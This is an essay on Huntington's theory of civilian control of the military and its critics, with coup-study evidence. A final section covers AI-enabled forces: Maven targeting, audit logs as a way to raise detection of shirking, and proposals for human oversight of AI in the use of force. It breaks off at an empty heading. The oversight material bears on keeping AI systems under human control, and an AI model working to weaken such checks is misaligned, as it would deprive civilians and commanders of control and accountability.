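# Huntington's theory of civilian control and AI-enabled armed forces

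## Huntington's theory: control through a professional officer corps

Civilian control of the military means that lawful political authorities, not officers, decide whether a state uses force and for what ends. In the United States those authorities are the president and Congress. The best-known theory of how to secure such control comes from *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the American political scientist Samuel P. Huntington (1927–2008). He argued that a democracy does best to make its officers a self-governing profession. Under this arrangement, which he called objective civilian control, civilians leave military matters to the officers, and the officers stay out of politics and obey. Generations of American officers have learned some version of this theory. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College,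 as saying that soldiers absorb "Huntingtonian logic" from their first years as lieutenants.

### The problem and its Cold War setting

A force strong enough to defend a state is usually strong enough to seize it. This worry is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, and Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, reads Huntington as a modern answer to the question of who guards the guardians. A ruler can lower the risk of a coup by shrinking the army, splitting it into rival parts or filling its upper ranks with friends, but each of these makes defeat abroad more likely. Huntington described two pressures on a society's military institutions, which he called imperatives. The functional imperative comes from threats to the society's security and pushes them towards whatever wins wars. The societal imperative comes from the society's dominant ideas and institutions,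 which may be quite hostile to whatever wins wars.

For most of its history the United States had avoided the choice. Because it had two oceans and weak neighbours, it could keep a small regular army, raise a large one when war came and send most of it home afterwards. The Cold War changed this. By 1957 the country faced the Soviet Union with a large standing force that it expected to keep indefinitely, and Huntington doubted that such a force could coexist comfortably with American liberalism and its suspicion of concentrated power.

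Huntington also took a side in an older dispute among American soldiers. General Emory Upton, who wrote in the decades after the Civil War, admired the Prussian army and wanted a standing professional force with authority over military operations. General John McAuley Palmer, who was still arguing the opposite during the Second World War, thought it dangerous to give professionals a monopoly on command and wanted an army of citizen-soldiers with close ties to American society. Brooks places Huntington firmly on Upton's side. Huntington's book was controversial when it first appeared, partly because some readers took its praise of Prussia as glorifying militarism.

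### What makes an officer a professional

Huntington began by arguing that the modern officer is a professional in the same sense as a doctor or lawyer. He identified expertise, responsibility and corporateness as the defining characteristics of a profession.

The officer's expertise is the "management of violence", a phrase Huntington took from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. It covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning its activities, and directing it in and out of combat. The ability to direct an organisation whose function is armed combat distinguishes the officer from someone who can only fly an aircraft or aim a gun. Huntington thought one could measure an officer's competence by the size and complexity of the organisation he was fit to direct.

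Responsibility is a professional's duty to a client, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. An officer's client is society as a whole, and he may use his skill only for purposes that society approves through the state. A mercenary may know as much about fighting, but he sells his knowledge to whoever pays, so Huntington did not count him as a professional.

Huntington used "corporateness" to mean that officers form a distinct body with its own schools, standards of entry and promotion, and a shared sense of being different from laymen. An officer's commission is roughly equivalent to a doctor's licence.

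Huntington counted enlisted soldiers as part of the military organisation but not of the military profession, because they apply violence but do not manage it. He classed their work as a trade. This distinction matters to his theory because he thought civilian control depended on the attitudes of the officers who direct the force. If those officers are loyal and obedient, the chain of command carries their obedience down to everyone else.

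Officers of this kind were a fairly recent invention. Mercenaries had led European armies until the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) and aristocrats after it. Neither group met Huntington's definition, because mercenaries served for money and aristocrats owed their rank to birth. He proposed 6 August 1808 as the date the profession began, when Prussia decreed that education and professional knowledge would be the only qualifications for a commission in peacetime. The Prussian reformers wanted a system in which average men could win through superior education, organisation and experience, rather than one that depended on born military geniuses.

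### Subjective control

Civilians had controlled soldiers before 1808, and many went on doing so by the older methods, which Huntington called subjective civilian control. Parties, classes and branches of government have conflicting interests, so nobody can raise the power of civilians in general over the military. In practice, one civilian group raises its own power over the military and calls the result civilian control. People sometimes take Huntington's term to mean legal limits on the military's freedom of action, but he did not define it that way.

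Huntington distinguished three forms of civilian control by the kind of group or principle that benefits. The first is control by a government institution. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England, Crown and Parliament both claimed the army, and Parliament's supporters meant control by Parliament when they demanded civilian control. The second is control by a social class, which became an issue in Europe somewhat later, when the aristocracy and the middle class competed for officers' posts. The third is control by constitutional form, which rests on the belief that only one type of constitution, generally democracy, can keep soldiers subordinate. Huntington rejected that belief, pointing out that officers in a democracy can gain great political power by legitimate means and that a dictator can firmly control his generals.

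Dictators usually control the military by turning it into a party army. The ruling party splits the officer corps into competing groups, builds its own armed forces alongside the regular ones, and posts political commissars in military units with a separate line of command to the party. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, finds that Huntington's account of subjective control accurately fits the Soviet Union of the early 1920s, though relations between party and officers became less adversarial once the officers had adopted the regime's values. Such an army obeys civilians, but only those of the ruling party, so a different group that came lawfully to power would have good reason to fear the officers it inherited.

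### Objective control

Subjective control works by making the military resemble whichever civilians are in charge. Objective control works, in Huntington's words, by "militarizing the military, making them the tool of the state". The argument for it is a chain in which each link depends on the one before:

1. Civilians and officers have separate spheres. Civilians settle policy and grand strategy, and officers settle operations and tactics.
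2. Civilians give officers autonomy inside the military sphere, so that officers answer to professional standards there.
3. Officers who live and advance by those standards develop a professional ethic in which obedience ranks as the highest virtue.
4. Officers with this ethic stay politically neutral. They owe their careers to no party and regard politics as somebody else's work.
5. The officer corps therefore obeys whoever lawfully governs, or as Huntington put it, "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state".

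Huntington's case for separating the military and political spheres rests on competence. Atkinson (2015), in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*, a monograph from the US Army War College, reconstructs it as two syllogisms that share the premise that the less competent should defer to the more competent. Officers know more about the military means of state action, so civilians should defer to them about means. Civilians know more about the ends, so officers should defer to them about ends. Because means serve ends, officers are subordinate to civilians. The sociologist Morris Janowitz and later critics dispute that anyone can separate the two spheres so cleanly.

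Huntington argued that officers should defer to civilians about ends even though civilians often show no great wisdom about them, and much of his theory depends on this argument. One officer can show another that a plan is bad because military efficiency has fairly concrete and objective criteria. But an officer who thinks the government's goals are foolish can't prove it, because there is no commonly accepted standard of political wisdom, and his expertise in war gives his opinion no special standing. Huntington concluded that the officer must take the statesman's superior political judgement as given. He found the same division in Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, who wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic. Officers need freedom to master the grammar, but the logic, meaning the purpose of the fighting, has to come from politics.

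Huntington expected autonomous officers to obey rather than grow more ambitious because of their professional ethic, which he derived from the military function and not from a survey of officers. Someone whose job is to prepare for war will tend to expect conflict, distrust good intentions, put the group before the individual and ask for larger forces. He will seldom want war, because it endangers the state and the forces he has built. He will value hierarchy, because an army cannot work without it, and will think of himself as an instrument. Huntington called this outlook conservative realism. It was an ideal type, which he expected real officers to hold only to the extent that they were professional. That professional officers obey is therefore partly true by definition. Ashbrook's *Democracy at Arms*, an essay from an educational centre in Ohio, states bluntly that a military that does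 not obey is not professional.

Huntington's largest claim was that this arrangement removes the trade-off between safety and strength. Under subjective control, each civilian group that tries to tighten its hold promotes loyal officers over able ones or sets one service against another, and the army fights worse. When a foreign threat forces the government to strengthen the army again, civilian control weakens. He thought the habits that make professional officers good at their work (discipline, specialisation, indifference to party) also keep them out of politics. They keep the power they need for fighting but have as little political power as possible with respect to every civilian group. Germany was his main historical example. Its officer corps had reached a standard of professionalism that he considered unmatched, which the Nazi regime then destroyed by subordinating the corps to the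 party. In his view, both German and Japanese security suffered when the balance between soldiers and statesmen broke down.

### One decision, divided

Huntington gave the officer three duties to the state. The officer represents the needs of military security to civilian leaders, advises them on the military consequences of the options they are considering, and carries out their decisions, including those the officer thinks are mistaken.

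Suppose a hostile state occupies an island that belongs to an ally. The service chiefs report that retaking it would need two divisions and control of the air, would last about three months, and would leave another region thinly defended. They may add that their forces are too small to do all this and ask for more. The president and Congress, not the chiefs, decide whether retaking the island is worth it. They might settle for sanctions, or they might authorise a war to recover the island but rule out any attack on the enemy's mainland, for fear that a third power would join in. The chiefs may believe that sparing the mainland airfields will double their losses, and they ought to say so before the civilians decide, but after the decision they plan within the limit.

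The officers then decide where to land, in what order to commit the battalions and when to pull one back. These are military questions, and a president who began directing the battalions himself would have left his own field of competence for theirs. The ban on mainland strikes also affects tactics, but it is a civilian decision because the reason for it is political.

### When an officer may disobey

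Huntington considered loyalty and obedience the highest military virtues, but he thought they had limits. In hard cases, he asked who was more competent to judge the point in dispute.

Huntington held that an officer should obey even if he believes a policy will ruin the country, and he applied this rule strictly. He faulted both the German officers who joined the resistance to Hitler and General Douglas MacArthur, whom President Truman dismissed in 1951 after public disagreements over the Korean War, for forgetting that questions of war and peace are not for officers to decide.

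Huntington concluded that professional standards justify officers in disobeying orders that are foolish in a purely military sense. Atkinson's 2015 monograph quotes his example of Hitler deciding, late in the Second World War, whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat. A statesman is not presumed to be more competent than officers in such matters, and officers can recognise the order as absurd by those standards. This exception to obedience covers only orders that lie strictly within the military realm and have no political implications.

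In Huntington's theory, an officer may disobey a statesman who knows that he is acting illegally. If the statesman insists that the order is lawful and the officer doubts it, the courts should decide, and the officer should accept their ruling. If there is no time for a ruling, or if the standing of the courts is itself in doubt, the officer has to study the law and decide for himself, giving considerable weight to the statesman's view.

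Huntington had the most trouble with orders that conflict with an officer's morality. His example was an order to exterminate the people of an occupied territory. The statesman has no special competence on such a question, and the soldier cannot hand over his conscience to anyone. Yet statesmen sometimes break ordinary moral rules for the good of the state, and an officer who refuses to obey sets his private judgement against both the state's welfare and his professional duty. Huntington wrote that the officer's duty as a soldier to obey conflicts with his duty as a man to disobey. He expected the officer to obey except in the most extreme cases, and thought the officer would only rarely be justified in following his conscience instead.

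### President and Congress

All of this assumes that an officer can tell who his lawful civilian superior is, but in the United States he has two, the president and Congress. In his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington argued that the Constitution, commonly said to guarantee civilian control, hindered it in the twentieth century. The Framers had provided for civilian control in the only form they knew. No separate military profession existed in 1787, and they worried that one part of the government might use the army against the others, so they divided power over it. Congress raises and pays for the armed forces and makes rules for them, the president commands them, and the states share control of the militia.

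That division made sense as a guard against a would-be king, but once a professional officer corps existed, it gave officers several masters and a motive to play them off against one another. A general who loses an argument with the president can take it to Congress, where some members will welcome his support. A 1949 law confirmed that a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could bring recommendations to Congress on his own initiative if he first told the secretary of defense. Huntington listed cases between 1946 and 1956 in which Congress voted extra military money, for the Air Force and the Marine Corps among others. In three of them the president refused to spend the money, and Huntington thought these refusals were clearly unconstitutional.

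*The Soldier and the State* gives the example of a service chief whom Congress asks whether the president's defence budget is large enough. He thinks it is not. If he defends the budget, he withholds professional advice that Congress is entitled to and becomes a spokesman for the administration. If he gives his real opinion, he publicly criticises his commander in chief and helps the president's opponents. Either way he has entered politics, however neutral he wishes to be. Nix (2012), in *American Civil-Military Relations*, attributes to Huntington the view that the constitutional system inevitably draws military leaders into politics.

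Huntington also disliked the way the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. The title tempts presidents to act as generals, and it encourages the service chiefs to bypass the civilian secretary and deal directly with the president. He preferred what he called a balanced pattern, with the military chief under a civilian secretary, the secretary under the president, and the chief's authority confined to military matters. But he did not propose to rewrite the Constitution. He thought Americans would probably go on accepting weaker civilian control and lower professional standards in return for its other benefits.

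### The profession under deterrence

Six years after the book, Huntington (1963), in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, described an officer corps "reeling" from two revolutions since 1945. New technology had made the management of violence more complex and difficult, and strategy had shifted from mobilisation to deterrence. Before the Second World War, the United States had relied on raising its main forces after a war began. Cold War deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by being visibly ready to answer it, required large forces at all times and a substantial corps of professional officers to command them.

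The essay says that the profession then needed increasing expertise while its political power and influence declined. That is close to the combination objective control is meant to produce. But Huntington added that the new strategy called for new methods of civilian control and a new role for the military in making national policy. When forces exist mainly to deter war, their peacetime size and readiness are already part of foreign policy, so officers who advise on them come close to the political involvement that the theory rules out. Officers met these changes with uncertainty and some frustration.

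## The case against Huntington, and the evidence on coups

### Whether war can stay separate from politics

By 1963 Huntington conceded that deterrence was drawing officers towards politics. The American sociologist Morris Janowitz had already built a rival theory around that change. For *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he surveyed and interviewed officers, which Huntington had not done, and found that their profession was coming to resemble civilian management. By his count, the share of enlisted men with purely military jobs fell from more than nine in ten in the Civil War to fewer than three in ten after the Korean War, when the rest were mechanics, clerks and technicians.

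Janowitz also thought that military decisions had become political in themselves. A commander who puts bombers on alert alarms a rival government whether or not he means to, and if he treats the alert as a technical matter, he will handle it badly. Janowitz therefore wanted the armed forces to become what he called a constabulary force, "continuously prepared to act, committed to the minimum use of force", and seeking workable international relations instead of victory. He was comparing the armed forces to the police, who are always on duty and don't expect to win a final battle against crime.

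Officers in such a force have to understand politics, so their obedience can't depend on ignorance of it. Janowitz expected them to obey because of the values they share with the society they serve, their education and sense of honour, and civilians' close and informed interest in their work. Brooks notes that Janowitz, like Huntington, didn't want officers in party politics.

A defender of Huntington can object that a divided society has at least two sets of values for officers to share. Officers who adopt one set start to look as if they belong to one side, which is subjective control again. This is a practical worry in the United States, where officers have increasingly identified with a party, mainly the Republicans, since the 1970s. The objection is a good answer to Janowitz's remedy, but it does not address his diagnosis. If the alert is a political act, somebody has to judge it politically,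 and Huntington's division of labour does not provide for an officer who can.

Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of strategy, extended the argument to military operations. His *Supreme Command* (2002) describes how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, constantly questioned their generals about details in wartime. In 1941 Churchill read the report of an exercise that assumed Germany had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast, and asked how many ships and escorts the landing had taken and how the invaders were being supplied. He was no better a soldier than his staff, but his question exposed an assumption on which much planning rested. Cohen called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word on anything he chooses to decide. He thought America failed in Vietnam less because civilians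 meddled than because they never pressed the generals on how their way of fighting would win the war.

The weak point of Cohen's case is that he picked four of the ablest war leaders in modern history. Hitler also questioned his generals about details. A constitution has to work with average ministers, and a rule that invites all of them to direct operations will produce more bad interference than good. Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* in the *Australian Army Journal*, cites Lloyd George's rivalry with his generals in the First World War and Donald Rumsfeld's planning for Iraq in 2003 as examples of damaging friction. A Huntingtonian could add that the theory restricts a civilian's orders, not his questions, so Churchill was free to ask about the ships. But a general who knows that no question can lead to an order has less reason to answer carefully.

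### Why a professional might disobey

Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, disputed the link between professionalism and obedience. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* (Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster, 2019) summarises three reasons he gave in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) why professional officers might turn on a government. They come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power. They clash with ministers over recruitment, promotion and equipment because they think they know best. And they dislike being sent to suppress the government's opponents at home.

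Finer also objected that Huntington's claim was circular. German and Japanese officers were among the most highly trained in the world, yet they had intervened heavily in politics. Huntington treated such conduct as a lapse in professionalism, so no coup could count against his theory. Finer concluded that soldiers stay out of politics only if they also believe in the supremacy of civil government, and that professional training alone does not give them this belief.

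Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring schooling, expertise or promotion by merit separately from obedience, then testing whether armies with more of these things stage fewer coups. Huntington also gave a second answer in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), where he argued that the main causes of coups lie in weak political institutions and not in the character of armies. Objective control was supposed to make officers obey a group with legitimate authority, so the theory doesn't predict obedience where nobody has that authority. Finer similarly expected intervention where the public did not widely accept the procedures for transferring power. But this answer weakens Huntington's theory, because if professionalism secures obedience only where institutions are already strong, the institutions may account for most of that obedience.

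Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, dropped the assumption that officers obey because of who they are. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he borrowed agency theory from economics, where it describes an employer who cannot see everything an employee does. The civilian is the employer, or principal, and the military is the agent. The agent can "work", which means doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk", which means failing to do so. Even a hardworking officer shirks in this sense if he inflates the estimated cost of a mission he dislikes, leaks a plan to the press or carries out an order very slowly.

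In its simplest form, the theory predicts that the military complies when

*probability of detection × penalty > gain from shirking*.

Suppose a service would gain 3 units of whatever it values by dragging out a withdrawal it opposes, and would lose 10 if civilians caught it. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so the service shirks. At 50 per cent the expected penalty is 5 and it complies. The break-even point is 30 per cent. Civilians can raise the chance of detection with hearings, inspectors, a free press and rival services that report on one another. They can increase the penalty by dismissing people, and reduce the gain by appointing officers who already agree with them. Each of these has drawbacks, and close monitoring takes time that politicians would rather spend on something else.

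Feaver used the theory to explain civilian control during the Cold War. Huntington had warned that American society would have to become more conservative to be secure, but it stayed liberal and the armed forces stayed under control. Feaver argued that this was because civilians monitored the armed forces intrusively and officers expected to be punished if they shirked. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Huntington's recommendation of objective control, under which civilians leave officers alone in their own sphere.

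Huntington's defenders can reply using the same arithmetic. If the officers in the example have a sense of duty that lowers their payoff from disobedience by 4, whether or not anyone finds out, their gain of 3 becomes a loss of 1, and they comply without monitoring. This sense of duty may be the only thing that works in war, when civilians can see least.

Punishment can also depend on professional loyalty. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Civil-Military Relations Under Trump, With Kori Schake* (2025), the defence scholar Kori Schake points out that MacArthur was much more popular than Truman when Truman dismissed him. Truman published documents to support the decision, and it mattered that the Joint Chiefs and his defence secretary, the former general George Marshall, backed him. If the generals had sided with MacArthur, the penalty would have been much harder to impose. Feaver's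 model can include a sense of duty as one of the military's preferences, so the two theories are compatible, but they differ on how far a prudent government should rely on that sense of duty.

### Three paradoxes and the Afghanistan review

Brooks accepts that Huntington's norms give American officers a baseline of deference and skill. But she argues that the same norms also produce the opposite of what he wanted, and she describes three such paradoxes.

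The first is that the norms forbid political activity and also make it easier. An officer who has learned that he is a professional and that professionals are apolitical has little reason to ask whether his own conduct is political. Resignation in protest is her best example. A general who resigns to stop a decision may see this as a matter of conscience, but he makes the decision politically harder for an elected president. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to leave in protest over an unwise order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court martial.

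In the second paradox, civilians keep their authority but lose control, even though nobody disobeys, because nobody in civilian office knows enough about operations to tell whether they serve the government's purposes. Brooks takes her evidence from Donald Trump's first term, when he delegated decisions on raids and air strikes to commanders and said he was letting the military do its job. From October 2017 the command in Afghanistan kept casualty figures for Afghan forces secret, and in 2019 it stopped regularly assessing which districts the Taliban controlled. Congress and the public became less and less able to judge whether the fighting was leading to a smaller American role in the war, as Trump wanted.

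The third paradox, about effectiveness, is that Huntington's norms make officers good at operations but discourage them from asking what the operations are for. Brooks's example is Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Obama's stated goal was to defeat al-Qaeda and stop it from returning to Afghanistan or Pakistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, recommended a full counterinsurgency campaign against the Taliban and asked for 40,000 more troops.

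On 8 October officials asked McChrystal what he meant by "defeat", a word his report applied to the Taliban fourteen times. He said he meant "degrade". They asked whether the lesser aim would need fewer troops, and he said it would not. Civilians in the review kept raising two obstacles, the Afghan government's corruption and the shelter Pakistan gave to militants. According to the accounts Brooks uses, the military leaders tended to pass over both and return to how they would carry out the campaign.

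Vice President Joe Biden preferred a smaller effort aimed at al-Qaeda itself. McChrystal dismissed the idea in two pages. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, drafted a compromise that needed 10,000 to 20,000 troops, but the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, barred it from leaving the Pentagon. Meanwhile, McChrystal's assessment had leaked to the *Washington Post*, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, later blamed the leak on someone on McChrystal's staff. Obama approved 30,000 more troops, who would start leaving in July 2011. They pushed the Taliban back in the south but did little to build an Afghan state that could take over.

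Much of this seems to breach Huntington's rules rather than result from them. He told officers to advise on the options that civilians were considering and to stay out of public controversy, but Mullen withheld one of those options and somebody leaked. The surveys have a similar weakness, because officers who approve of resisting orders may not have absorbed the norm. Brooks also has no comparison group to show that officers taught Janowitz's theory behaved better.

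The reply works less well against the third paradox, because McChrystal was applying the theory as he understood it. In a 2019 interview he recalled telling his staff that the war was not theirs, that they were "technicians" and that they would "use the Sam Huntington model". He had considered whether he could manage with fewer soldiers, but not whether the whole approach suited the president's aim.

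In the *Australian Army Journal*, Brooks draws practical advice from this criticism. She writes that open disobedience is rare in democracies and that civilian control consists mostly of routine oversight, for which few democracies have fully developed procedures. Too little contact between civilians and officers does harm even where civilians are firmly in charge. She cites work by Anit Mukherjee, who found that Indian civil servants who discount military advice have held back procurement and planning. Brooks thinks officers should be nonpartisan, which rules out campaigning and lobbying for policies, but not so apolitical that they refuse to think about how politics affects a war.

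### Obedience to civilians who misuse the military

In an interview about *The State and the Soldier*, her 2025 history of American civil-military relations, Schake criticises Huntington on two grounds (Freedman, 2025). American civilians and officers worked together more closely during the Second World War than perhaps at any other time, yet Huntington counted that period as a failure. She also thinks he never dealt properly with praetorianism, the belief among soldiers that they are better than the civilians they serve. That belief is likely to grow in a separate corps with its own values.

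One of Schake's historical cases is hard to fit into any rule of neutrality. In 1867 and 1868 President Andrew Johnson and Congress were fighting over the treatment of the defeated South. Johnson removed his secretary of war, against a law Congress had passed, and gave the post to Ulysses S. Grant, who was already the army's commanding general. Congress threatened Grant with five years in prison if he kept it. Both Johnson and Congress had constitutional authority over Grant, so he had to take a side. He decided that in peacetime Congress came first, and Schake thinks he was right. Huntington's advice for such a case was to look to the courts or, failing them, to the law, but an officer who follows that advice is still making a political choice.

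Schake applies two tests to the present: whether the president can fire any officer he wants, and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. By late 2025 the second Trump administration had removed more than a dozen senior officers, mostly without explanation, and the armed forces had accepted the removals. She concluded that the officers were behaving well and the civilians badly. When Trump addressed some 800 senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, they attended as ordered but did not applaud what she considered a campaign speech.

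Schake, one of Huntington's harshest critics, comes close to vindicating him here. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that only the professionalism of American officers kept the country from having "Latin American style militaries". She disputes the isolation he prescribed but keeps its aims, obedience and neutrality. In *A Wake for Objective Control*, a review essay on her book, Hoffman (2026) recalls that only five years earlier experienced scholars had seen the opposite crisis, with military views dominating the Pentagon.

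Military obedience does not stop civilian leaders from misusing the military. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, suggested to Schake that a ruthless executive might use a subordinate military against American democracy. Schake shared this worry but did not want officers to judge which orders to follow, since that would place their judgement above that of elected civilians. "The military can't save us from the civilians we elect," she said. She looked instead to Congress, the courts and the states, which run elections. She still expected officers to make sure an order was lawful, though an officer who refuses one must prove that it is illegal, probably at a court martial.

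### Whether professional training prevents coups

Finer and Huntington made opposite predictions about professional officers, and since 2010 political scientists have tested versions of both. They usually measure training, which is easier to quantify than an ethic of obedience.

Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, examined American training of foreign officers in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. Most of their data came from International Military Education and Training, a US programme that pays for courses lasting from a few weeks to a year. Its curriculum includes civilian control and human rights, so if teaching the norm of civilian control prevents coups, countries that received more training should have had fewer of them. Savage and Caverley tested whether the number of trainees and the money spent were associated with military-backed coup attempts,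 controlling for wealth, growth, regime type, civil war, the time since the last coup and other influences.

Countries experienced such an attempt in 2.7 per cent of the years that followed a year without training, and in 5.3 per cent of those that followed a year with some. In the statistical models, the risk also roughly doubled when a country moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile for number of trainees. In an article for Fair Observer, the two researchers wrote that the risk in an average case rose from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent a year. The probability of a successful coup rose by about 0.8 percentage points.

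They argue that training strengthens officers in a way the government cannot offset. A ruler who receives weapons or money can spend what he saves on a rival guard force, but he can't redirect skills, contacts and prestige that belong to the officers themselves. Consistent with this account, other American military aid had no significant effect in their models, and training had no relation to coups without military backing. Some cases also fit. Four junior officers led the 1994 coup in Gambia, and three of them had recently trained in the United States.

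Ruby and Gibler, by contrast, studied foreign officers at American war colleges in 2010 and found that the training was associated with fewer coups. Theodore McLauchlin, Lee Seymour and Simon Pierre Boulanger-Martel, in an article that PRI (2022) discussed, used much fuller records and found the link to coups in only one American programme, a small part of the total. *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, a review of the field, describes the results as mixed and attributes this to loosely specified theories and a failure to separate the effects of different donor countries. The doubling therefore seems to be a fair description of one programme but weak evidence for a general law.

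Böhmelt and colleagues studied military academies, which are closer to what Huntington had in mind because they form officers at the start of their careers. Their data cover 1950 to 2004, and at least one coup attempt occurred in 4.8 per cent of country-years. Having an academy was associated with a yearly risk 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points higher, depending on the controls. They suggest that cadets acquire a common outlook, which may clash with the government's, and friends they can trust with a secret. In Thailand, the core group behind the 1981 coup attempt came from a single academy class. The association held when Böhmelt and colleagues lagged the academy variable by anything from one to twenty years, and it was strongest at sixteen to nineteen years, about when a graduate might command a battalion.

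They found a significant effect in autocracies, a weaker one in regimes between autocracy and democracy, and no significant effect in democracies. The result for democracies is too uncertain to show that professional schooling is harmless where government is legitimate, as Huntington's theory implies. The estimate was slightly larger than the one for autocracies, but it was based on 32 coup attempts, and its margin of error runs from odds about a quarter lower to odds more than seven times higher. Savage and Caverley, using different data, found that training did raise the risk in democracies.

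Both studies rely on observational data. Governments with strong armies are more likely to found academies, and some unmeasured feature of a country may lead both to training and to coups. The controls reduce this problem but do not remove it. The studies still undermine the simple claim that professional training keeps soldiers out of politics wherever they serve. Huntington's narrower claim, about officers who have both autonomy and a legitimate government to obey, is largely untested, because schooling is only one part of what he meant by a profession.

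The data are of very little use for studying established democracies. The United States had a military academy in every year of the sample, as did 45 per cent of the countries, so no comparison can show how its officers would have behaved without West Point. Such samples also include new and fragile democracies, whose experience may not apply to established ones. Coups are also the wrong thing to count in a country where the more likely failures are a leaked assessment, an option the Pentagon never presents to the president, or a president who treats the army as his supporters, because coup datasets record none of these.

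## When machines do soldiers' work: whose orders they follow

### AI as an aid to officers

Most military AI in use today helps officers rather than replacing them. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known system, speeds up finding and processing targets. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that engineers had built its tools to "amplify human judgment". But even an aid can unsettle Huntington's bargain, because officers earn their autonomy by knowing things civilians do not.

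In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, a 2018 article in War on the Rocks, Brooks expected AI to shrink what counts as distinctively military knowledge. The armed forces need commercial engineers to adapt these systems, so officers have to share work that Huntington reserved for them, and some will resist. She cited General Matthew Ridgway as a precedent. He campaigned against President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear retaliation in the 1950s because he feared it would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. AI may also shorten the chain of command. The commander of a carrier strike group might one day tell a system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the officers who now coordinate its defence.

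Brooks also thought that AI would make oversight harder. Civilians already know less than officers about military affairs, and a recommendation that nobody can explain widens the gap. It gives officers more room to shirk, in Feaver's sense, since a general can present his preferred option as the machine's. Alternatively, civilians may disregard such recommendations. Brooks doubted that political leaders would accept military advice as strange as the move Google's Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which was so unusual that its opponent, Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it.

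Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expected civilian leaders to accept AI-backed military advice too readily. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers", and his civilian superiors dismissed the figure as wildly wrong. They could do so at little political risk because it was one man's opinion. Echevarria argued that overruling him would have been much riskier if a respected predictive system had supported his estimate, and that civilians might keep the legal authority to decide but stop daring to use it. They could buy their own analysis, but that would add a company to the dialogue between civilians and the military.

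Echevarria called his article speculative. His best example is West Point's football team, which follows its analytics on fourth down because the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. But wars are rare and differ from one another, so no system will soon have a comparable record on how many troops an occupation needs. Civilians would have good reason to doubt a system's forecast of that number, though they would need advisers who could explain why.

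### Whether the profession can absorb it

Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting AI*, think officers can master AI as they have mastered earlier technologies. They spent two years observing the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as it tried out commercial AI in its targeting. They accept much of Brooks's premise, noting that AI expertise lies mostly in industry and universities, whereas during the race for the atomic bomb the expertise lay inside the defence establishment. They warn that the military's status as a profession is at risk if officers fail to acquire this expertise. They recommend some AI training for nearly everyone in uniform, formal certification and perhaps a separate technology corps. Future war, they write, will be "as much about managing data as it is about managing violence", which updates the phrase Huntington used to define an officer's expertise.

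They also propose a way to keep the commander responsible. He sets a dial from low to high for how much risk he will tolerate, and the system gives a confidence level for each target it identifies. If both are low, people lead every step. If both are high, the machine runs every step except the last, when a leader reviews the target and gives the order. The commander is then responsible for a judgement about risk, which his training prepares him for better than a judgement about neural networks. But the method depends on how accurate the system's confidence levels are, and a system trained to recognise tanks in the desert may misidentify a snow-covered tank with high confidence.

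*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, similarly argues that AI adds to military expertise without replacing its core. Australian gunners already use a computer to produce their firing data, but someone checks the data by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. The article also recommends drills with the AI switched off and logs that an auditor can inspect.

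Such logs might help civilians more than officers. A planning system can record every option it produced, the data it used and who rejected the result. Admiral Mullen would have found it harder to keep General Cartwright's compromise inside the Pentagon if Congress had been able to inspect a record of the options. Such a record raises the probability of detection in Feaver's inequality, but only if someone outside the military has the right to read it.

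Oversight of military AI has so far lagged behind its use. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, about ten times what it could have processed before Maven. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the legislators responsible for oversight did not know what part AI played in that campaign. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because faster targeting leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A strike hit an elementary school in Minab during the campaign, but nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and recent reporting suggests that commanders bypassed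 warnings about outdated intelligence.

A bipartisan House bill of July 2026, H.R. 9729, would put some of this into law. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the Pentagon would have to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves AI. For five years, commanders would also have to check targets against a source that AI alone did not generate. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) adds that missile defence would be exempt. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal in June pointed out that the executive can waive or quietly revise its directives without asking Congress.

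### Replacing the people who might refuse

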